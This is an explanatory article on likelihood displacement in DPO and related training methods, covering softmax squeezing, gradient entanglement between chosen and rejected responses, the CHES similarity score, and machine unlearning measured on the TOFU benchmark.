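# Likelihood displacement beyond DPO: unlearning, other preference losses and on-policy reinforcement learning

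## Likelihood displacement in DPO and the idea of a negative gradient

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training shifts the model towards answers like the preferred ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training.

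DPO has an odd side effect, which is that the better answers often become less probable as training goes on. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers in connection with it. It remains unclear how much of the effect is specific to DPO and how much comes from features that DPO shares with other training methods, some of which use no comparisons.

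### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a number called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

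$$\pi(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Because of the shared denominator, the probabilities always add up to one. No token can lose probability without other tokens gaining it.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in view. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

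$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

This sum is the log-probability of the response. It is never above zero, and for an answer of ordinary length it is far below zero, typically around −247 for a small model on dialogue data. Any particular long answer is therefore extremely improbable to begin with, and nearly all the probability lies on responses that nobody has labelled.

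Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these numbers. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of good responses to a set of prompts. Other responses lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one. DPO usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. "Chosen" means only that a judge ranked it above the other response, and the difference can be slight. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of responses from several models with GPT-4 as the judge. In one pair both responses are "Female.", and in another they differ in little more than the words "the protagonist".

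The source of the responses also matters. Training is on-policy when the responses were just sampled from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an earlier version of the model or from elsewhere. The original DPO recipe samples response pairs from the model once, before training, and uses them as a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. Both approaches are off-policy because the responses stay fixed while the model changes with every update.

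DPO involves two models: the policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the one in training, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the model from before this stage. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

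Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1, that governs how far the policy may drift from the reference model. The formula becomes easier to read after regrouping. Let the margin $m$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

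The reference model's margin never changes, so for a given pair the loss depends on a single quantity, the policy's margin.

Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −20 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The margin between the responses is then zero under both models, and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the chosen response to −15 and lowers the rejected one to −30, the policy's margin grows to 15 and, with $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.20. If training instead lowers the chosen response to −25 and the rejected one to −40, the margin and the loss are the same, but the chosen response has become about 150 times less probable.

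This insensitivity to absolute probabilities comes from the derivation of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then write each response's reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for that reward, which introduces a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term. In principle, comparisons covering every possible response would still determine the absolute probabilities, because they must add up to one, but a dataset with two responses per prompt covers far too few.

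The second pattern, in which both numbers fall, is the one that occurs in practice. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs of human-labelled dialogue. Between the first pass over the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, with more than half of the drop in the first hundred passes. The average for the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the margin widened from 11.7 to 128.6.

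A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than anyone would use to build a product, so the size of the fall means little. But a fall is typical, and Yang and colleagues found that the average log-probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to chosen responses fell on test pairs too.

### What counts as displacement, and a test with one-token answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the effect its name and a formal definition. Take a model before training ($\theta_{\text{init}}$) and after it ($\theta_{\text{fin}}$), and require that the preference loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ went down. Likelihood displacement occurred if

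$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Likelihood displacement occurs when the chosen responses lose log-probability on average even though the loss improves. The same comparison works for a single pair. The definition covers a family of losses that depend on the margin, including DPO.

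The probability that the chosen response loses goes to other responses, and Razin and colleagues classify displacement by how good those responses are. It is benign if they are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

Earlier work had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the responses, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removed almost all of these complications. Each prompt presented a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing, which the model was to answer with one token. After a brief SFT stage, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one random prompt with one pair of tokens, such as "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. They repeated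 this for ten prompts and excluded any run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable optimisation could not explain the result.

With Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" first rose by an average of 0.53 within five steps, then fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The last two figures are averages over the runs and record the largest drop between any two points in training, so 0.99 is the peak, not the starting value. Most of the lost probability moved to lowercase "yes", with or without a leading space. The model still agreed with the statement at the end, so this case is benign under the definition.

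The catastrophic case came from a pair with similar meanings. When the team trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and after five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25, the probability had moved to " no" with a leading space, which is harmless. So even in this case, whether the outcome is catastrophic depends on when training stops, and real training runs stop at a point chosen for other reasons.

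Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argued earlier, in *From r to Q*, that the fall is to be expected when the SFT stage used the chosen responses. Averaged over the reference model's own samples, the log-ratio of policy to reference model equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far apart two distributions are. Any change to the model's distribution must therefore lower the average log-probability of those samples, which resemble the chosen responses after SFT on them. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to any training that changes the model, not only DPO, and it doesn't show where the probability goes. The SFT stage also isn't necessary for the fall, since Razin and colleagues skipped it and still saw the probability of "Yes" drop from 0.94 to 0.10 in Llama-3-8B. Skipping SFT made the drops much smaller in OLMo-1B but made the drop for "Yes" over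 "No" larger in Gemma-2B.

Likelihood displacement can have serious consequences with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers sampled from the model before training, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They describe these pairs as on-policy, but strictly that was true only for the first update, because the pairs were not resampled as the model changed.

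### The negative gradient

The gradient of the DPO loss shows where the downward pressure comes from. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{ref}} - m_\theta)\big)$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the brackets pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up, and the second pushes that of the rejected response down. Both terms have the same weight $w$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. The downward push is the negative gradient. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines it as multiplying the gradient of a response's likelihood by a negative coefficient.

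The same parameters produce both responses, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. If this effect outweighs the increase from the term that favors the chosen response, the chosen response becomes less likely. Without the term that lowers the rejected response, DPO on a single pair would be a reweighted form of SFT, and a small enough step could only make the chosen response more likely. Displacement in this setting therefore requires a negative gradient. The case of many pairs is more complicated, because updates for one prompt also affect the responses to others.

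DPO shares this ingredient with methods that otherwise look different. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds it in machine unlearning, which tries to remove private or harmful material from a model, and in the reinforcement learning methods PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). IPO, in the table below, is a variant of DPO that uses a different function of the margin.

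| Method | Pushes up | Pushes down | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Good responses | Nothing | Fixed dataset |
| Unlearning by a purely negative loss | Nothing | Responses to forget | Fixed dataset |
| DPO, IPO | Chosen response | Rejected response | Fixed dataset |
| PPO, GRPO | Samples that score better than expected | Samples that score worse than expected | The model itself, during training |

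Dropping the negative gradient to prevent likelihood displacement would generally hurt performance. In experiments on toy problems and full-scale language models, Tajwar and colleagues found that methods with a negative gradient or on-policy sampling generally did better than methods that only raise likelihoods. The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely produced the best responses.

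### Three candidate causes

Lowering a response's probability might be enough on its own to cause displacement. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the softmax does not distribute it evenly. In the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability to the most likely response, while other unlikely responses, possibly including the chosen one, also lose probability. If this is the main cause, unlearning should show much the same behaviour even when the data contain no chosen response.

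Another possible cause of likelihood displacement is training on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues that a loss on this margin doesn't specify what each log-probability should be, and that it makes the change in the chosen log-probability depend on the gradient of the rejected one. When the two gradients overlap strongly, as they may for responses with similar internal embeddings, both log-probabilities rise or fall together. If so, other margin-based losses should have the same problem, and changing the relative weights on raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one should affect it.

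The cause might also be training on responses that the model did not sample. A fixed dataset can contain rejected responses that the model would almost never produce, and every pass over the data lowers their probability further. DPO's weight $w$ shrinks as the margin grows, not as the rejected response's own probability falls. In on-policy training, the model soon stops sampling a response that has become improbable, so training stops lowering its probability. If this explanation is right, PPO and GRPO should suffer less from likelihood displacement.

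DPO on a fixed dataset combines all of these conditions, so a falling chosen log-probability there is compatible with each explanation. Methods that lack one of the conditions are more informative, but their results may not fully apply to other methods. Wang and colleagues measured, at points during DPO training, whether each half of the loss (the upward push on chosen answers and the downward push on rejected ones) moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On held-out prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from the upward half, and the downward half made no clear contribution. In unlearning, where the downward push acts alone, it moved the model steadily towards its final answers.

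## How one training step changes the probability of other responses

A training step that lowers the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of other responses, through the softmax normalisation and through the parameters that all responses share. A small example shows the effect of normalisation alone.

### Normalisation and the squeezing effect

Take a model with one prompt and four possible one-token answers, A to D, and suppose that training can set each answer's logit independently. Shared parameters then play no part. The log-probability of an answer $y$ has slope $1-p_y$ in its own logit and $-p_i$ in the logit of any other answer $i$, so a downward step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

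$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The step lowers the logit of the penalised answer and raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest answer gets the biggest boost. With $\eta = 1$, which is much larger than a real training step, the probabilities change as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
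| After penalising D | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| After penalising A | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |

Penalising D raises the probability of A alone. B and C lose probability even though nothing in the training data penalises them. D loses 0.037 and A gains 0.108, so about two thirds of A's gain comes from B and C. Penalising A, by contrast, raises the probability of all three other responses.

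A short calculation shows which answers gain. *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out the standard first-order identity for the softmax, $\Delta p_i = p_i\big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \Delta z_j\big)$. Inserting the downward step gives, for every answer other than $y$,

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,(p_i + p_y - S), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2$$

$S$ is the probability that two independent samples from the model are the same, and it is close to one when the model is confident. An unpenalised answer gains probability if its own probability plus that of the penalised answer exceeds $S$, and otherwise it loses probability. In the example, $S$ is 0.435. When D is penalised, the sums are 0.65 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.15 for C, so only A gains. When A is penalised, the smallest sum is 0.65, so B, C and D all gain.

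Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it for a classifier with a fixed feature vector and a trainable output layer. In that setting, the penalised answer always loses probability and the likeliest of the remaining answers always gains. Ren adds that likely answers tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the model is confident or when the penalised answer was already improbable.

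All of this follows from the inequality. $S$ can never exceed the largest probability in the distribution, so the top answer always satisfies the inequality. In a confident model, $S is high, so few other answers satisfy it. When the target is improbable, even fewer do, because $p_y$ adds almost nothing to their side.

The downward push also gets stronger as the target becomes less likely, because it lowers the target's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$, which approaches $\eta$ as $p_y$ falls. An upward push has the same factor, which shrinks towards zero as the target becomes more likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this asymmetry geometrically. Under a negative gradient, the gap between the model's probabilities and the training target grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper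 uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, but it is more useful to distinguish them because squeezing is a mechanism and displacement is an outcome that may have other causes.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a slightly different rule, in which penalising one token boosts another in proportion to the product of their probabilities. The penalised token's probability appears as an extra factor because the rule differentiates the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Under this rule, the pressure on a penalised response would shrink as the response became rare. DPO uses log-probabilities, so it does not have this factor, only its margin-dependent weight $w$.

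Language models are often far more confident about the next token than the model in the example. If A has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the same step against D raises A to about 0.99 and cuts B and C from 0.01 to 0.004. These changes are small in absolute terms, but B and C have each lost about 60% of their probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the squeezing effect in plain logistic regression and reported that penalizing a very unlikely class produced almost no update, with a change of about three millionths. In such a state, the log-probabilities of bystanders can keep falling, so displacement can continue while the probabilities barely move.

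Ren looked for signs of squeezing in real DPO runs, using models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets. When training switched to DPO after ten epochs of SFT, the log-probabilities of most tracked responses fell much faster than they had during SFT. These responses included ungrammatical strings of words that resembled neither the chosen nor the rejected response. The log-probability of one tracked sequence rose steadily. At each position, this sequence contained the token that the model ranked first given the preceding part of the chosen response. Squeezing predicts both the fall in nearly all responses and the rise in those the model already ranked highly.

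Ren attributes the drop in a chosen response's probability largely to the other examples in the dataset. Each rejected response only weakly affects the answers to other prompts, but the effects of thousands add up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw the probability of chosen tokens fall in runs with a single prompt.

### Shared parameters and overlapping gradients

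In a real network, training cannot set logits one at a time. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response with respect to the model's parameters. (The subscripts $w$ and $l$ are conventional for chosen and rejected.) One step on any loss that depends on these two log-probabilities changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l)$$

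The update weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ depend on the loss. In DPO they are equal, while some other pairwise losses make them differ. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$, so

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \|g_w\|^2 - d_l \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

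In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan and colleagues derive these formulas and call the dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". In the first line, the first term is the effect of the chosen response's own gradient. The second term is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability, and it lowers the chosen response's probability too whenever the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is positive. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same equations in continuous time and report that the two gradients are typically positively correlated in fine-tuning.

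With equal update weights, as in DPO, three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Size of the gradient inner product |
|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | Below both $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ |
| Both fall | Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ |
| Both rise | Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |

The inner product of two vectors can't exceed both of their squared norms. To first order, the chosen response's probability therefore never falls while the rejected response's probability rises, and the margin never shrinks.

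Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2$ is 100, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 196 and the inner product is 112. With $\eta$ = 0.01 and both update weights equal to 1, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.12 and the rejected response's falls by 0.84. The margin therefore widens by 0.72 even though the chosen response becomes less likely. This requires the rejected response to have the larger gradient, as well as overlap between the two gradients. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient was larger. One reason is that, under a softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be larger when the token is improbable. As training makes the rejected response less likely, its gradient can grow, and so can its effect on the chosen response.

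Changing the balance of the weights changes the outcome. In the same example, setting $d_w$ to 1.4 and leaving $d_l$ at 1 makes the chosen response gain 0.28 and the rejected one lose 0.39. Any ratio $d_w/d_l$ between 1.12 and 1.75 would separate the two. Chen and colleagues call the condition for this separation the disentanglement band, and with a positive inner product it requires

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}$$

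The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. A ratio of $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ always lies inside it, which is why Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting. If the ratio is too high, the rejected response also becomes more likely. In safety training, where the aim may be to make the rejected response rare, that is a failure even if the chosen response becomes more likely too.

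These formulas already include the effect of normalisation. For one-token answers with free logits, the inner product is $S - p_w - p_l$, which is positive exactly when penalising one answer would lower the other's probability through squeezing. Shared parameters add further overlap and also connect different prompts. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that training on a second pair usually lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen token if that token is the rejected one in the second pair. This can happen even when the two pairs have no token in common, provided that the first prompt already makes the second pair's chosen token more likely than its rejected one.

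### Why similar responses have overlapping gradients

Preference pairs often contain two answers with much of the same wording. Yuan and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the responses differ by a single token in the middle. Before that token, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one cancel out, because both act on the same tokens in the same context. At the differing position, the chosen token gains probability. After it, the two responses have the same tokens in different contexts, and the chosen response tends to lose probability there.

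To see why, suppose that the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", and that the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one. The upward push on the logit of "sentiment" is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the two contexts shared their logits completely, the logit would fall. A longer shared ending repeats this loss at more positions, and the total can eventually outweigh the gain at the word that differs. This argument depends on the assumptions that the shared tokens are at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one, and that a change in one context carries over fully to the other, which a real network only approximates.

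Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one, in several formats:

- a single token, "Positive" against "Negative"
- a short suffix, as in "Positive sentiment"
- a long suffix, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement"

The chosen log-probability rose in the single-token format, fell with the short suffix, and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, soon turned negative for single tokens. It stayed positive with a suffix and was higher for the longer suffix. In another format, with shared words on both sides of the label, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical tokens were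 almost parallel.

The order of the results fits the theory, but the predicted threshold does not. In the two suffix formats, the measured inner products were too small for the first-order formula to predict a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, but it fell anyway. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. Another possible reason is that the formula counts only a pair's own update. Every pair in a format ended with the same suffix, so updates for other tweets may also have lowered the probability of those tokens.

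The contrast between tokens suggests that sparing the parts of a rejected response that overlap with good answers could help. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares the gradient of each rejected token with that of the paired chosen response and with the average over all chosen responses, and protects tokens whose gradient aligns with either. The choice of average seems to matter little, since replacing the single average with four cluster averages raised the method's overall benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94.

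Counting shared tokens works less well on ordinary preference data, where two answers can have a similar meaning and few words in common. Razin and colleagues therefore measure similarity inside the model. They add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of a response. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are these sums for the chosen and the rejected response, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

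$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for a fall in probability under DPO, an inner product minus a squared norm, but uses sums of embeddings instead of gradients. The exact expression weights every pair of token positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so the score sets them all to 1. Computing it requires only one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

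To test CHES, the team used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs taken at five points between the lowest and highest scores. On UltraFeedback, for every model, the ranking of the groups by CHES perfectly matched their ranking by change in chosen log-probability. Chosen log-probability fell severely in groups with high scores and rose in groups with low scores. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes that turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings identified the harmful pairs.

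Length explains some of this success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of the two responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. The score therefore reflects length as well as similarity of content. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a long response can also have a large gradient, and the preferred response's probability can fall only if the rejected response has the larger gradient.

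A length-normalised version of the score still helped in the refusal experiment, where DPO had made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Researchers have since adapted this kind of score to GRPO.

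### Whether a one-token chosen response can fall

Results for one-token responses seem to conflict. Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO makes the chosen token more likely and the rejected one less likely, and their GPT-2 result agrees. But Razin and colleagues saw the probability of the chosen token collapse in Llama-3-8B, and they prove that this can happen.

The difference arises because Yuan and colleagues hold the hidden embedding fixed and train only the output layer, the stored vectors that turn an embedding into logits. They also assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens. The gradient inner product is then $-\|h\|^2/M$, where $h$ is the hidden embedding. Because this is negative, it can only raise the chosen token's probability.

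The even spread is not essential. With $h$ fixed, the downward push on the rejected token raises every other logit in proportion to its probability, while the upward push on the chosen token lowers every other logit in the same proportion. DPO weights the two pushes equally, so these side effects cancel, leaving the chosen logit higher, the rejected logit lower and the others unchanged. In the example with four answers, choosing B over D with $\eta = 1$ takes B from 0.25 to 0.49 and D from 0.05 to 0.01. Razin and colleagues prove that with a fixed hidden embedding and a single one-token pair, the chosen token never loses probability, whatever distribution the model starts from.

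Squeezing therefore can't explain the one-token collapses. Razin and colleagues explain them by letting the hidden embedding train as well. Write $W_z$ for the stored vector of token $z$, with $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the chosen and rejected tokens. The rate at which the chosen log-probability changes is then proportional to

$$(1 - p_+ + p_-)\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; \Big\langle W_+ - \sum_z p_z W_z,\; W_+ - W_- \Big\rangle$$

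The first term comes from training the output layer and is never negative. The second comes from training the hidden embedding, which moves in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. This raises the logit of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction, whether or not the token appears in the training pair. If the vectors of the model's other likely tokens lie further along this direction than the chosen token's vector, the second term is negative. The chosen token's probability falls when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

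This also helps to explain where the probability goes. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, as "No" and "Never" probably do, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can favour "Yes". When "Yes" is preferred over "No", the difference keeps more of the meaning of "Yes", and the gains went mostly to other spellings of "Yes".

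The two theorems are compatible, and so are the experiments. When training can change the embeddings, the chosen token's probability may rise or fall depending on the geometry of the model's vectors, and it rose for GPT-2 small on sentiment labels. The theory of Razin and colleagues is still a simplification because it treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas a network computes all of them from the same weights.

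Ren accepts that squeezing cancels out for a single token but argues that it returns in longer responses. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same distribution. Ren illustrates this with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before, using fixed random features. Training on random positive sequences alone flattened the model's predictions, while adding equally weighted negative sequences of the same length made them more peaked. This shows that squeezing can persist in paired training when contexts differ, though a more peaked distribution doesn't by itself mean that the positive sequences lost probability.

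Ren also tried to reduce squeezing by including the rejected responses in the SFT stage, so that they were no longer improbable when DPO began. Other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO. ChatGPT preferred the modified model's answers to the standard pipeline's in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, the share rose from 47% to 60%. This supports the prediction that penalties on unlikely responses do the most damage, but it doesn't show that normalisation is the cause. Making a rejected response more likely also tends to shrink its gradient, and the formula for shared parameters predicts that a smaller gradient would protect the chosen response too.

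## Unlearning by gradient ascent and by negative preference optimization

The most direct methods of machine unlearning only lower the probability of the unwanted text, which may be private details, copyrighted passages or hazardous knowledge. Their loss has no term that raises the probability of a better answer.

The cleanest way to remove the data is to retrain the model without them, but this usually costs too much for a large model. Researchers therefore fine-tune the existing model to try to approximate the retrained one. They divide the original training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which contains everything else.

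The retrained model has seen only the retain set, but its output still overlaps with the forgotten answers. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, compared two versions of Llama-2-7B on questions about invented authors. The version trained on all the biographies scored 0.99 for overlap with the wording of the correct answers. The version trained without the biographies being asked about still scored 0.41, presumably because the answers repeat words from the questions and follow a common template. An unlearning method that drives this overlap to zero therefore overshoots its target, which is the retrained model's score.

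### How TOFU measures forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark used to test most of these methods. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, so a model can have learned about them only by fine-tuning on these 4,000 pairs. The standard tasks are to remove the model's knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) while keeping its knowledge of the others.

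To check whether a model still knows a fact, TOFU compares a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde a$, with five false answers $\hat a_i$ that follow the same template. The truth ratio for a question $q$ is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \pi(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{\pi(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for length by turning the probability of a whole answer into an average per token. A model that has learned the fact gives the true paraphrase a higher probability than the alternatives, so its ratio is low.

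Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios on the forget set come from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test detects almost no difference between them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so passing is easier with the 40 questions of the 1% task than with the 400 of the 10% task. A model that has forgotten too much also fails, since it no longer resembles the retrained one.

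Model utility measures how well the model retains everything it should keep. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three metrics to questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts. The metrics are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, and a score based on the truth ratio. A single score near zero brings the harmonic mean close to zero.

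*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, from late 2026, still uses TOFU. It picks each method's settings by the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, because utility alone would favour a model that had barely forgotten anything, and forget quality alone would favour one that had collapsed.

### Damage without a chosen response

A purely negative loss has no chosen response to displace. What can suffer instead is every answer outside the forget set. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of a forgotten answer's log-probability and $g_r$ that of a retained answer. A small step of size $\eta$ against the forgotten answer changes the retained one by

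$$\Delta \log \pi_r \approx -\eta\,\langle g_r, g_f\rangle$$

This is the first-order formula for a preference pair with $d_w$ set to zero. Unlike a chosen response in DPO, a retained answer has no upward push to offset the side effect unless the developer adds one. In TOFU the overlap is probably large, because GPT-4 wrote all the answers from the same prompt. The model first gives wrong answers about authors it should remember and later, if training continues, loses fluency.

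### Gradient ascent and catastrophic collapse

Gradient ascent turns ordinary training around. It lowers the log-probability of the forget set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_F$ is the forget set. (The name comes from the equivalent view that training climbs the usual prediction loss.) A probability can approach zero without ever reaching it, and its logarithm then falls without limit. The loss therefore has no lower bound, and training has no natural end.

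The gradient also does not fade once the model has forgotten the answer. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the size of the gradient on its logit is proportional to $1-p$, as in the squeezing example, so it grows as the answer's probability falls.

*Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses a simple feedforward network and concludes that gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss can make the final layer's weights and gradients grow without bound. To prevent this, it passes the trainable weights through a bounded function.

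Most practitioners add a retain loss instead, which is ordinary training on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

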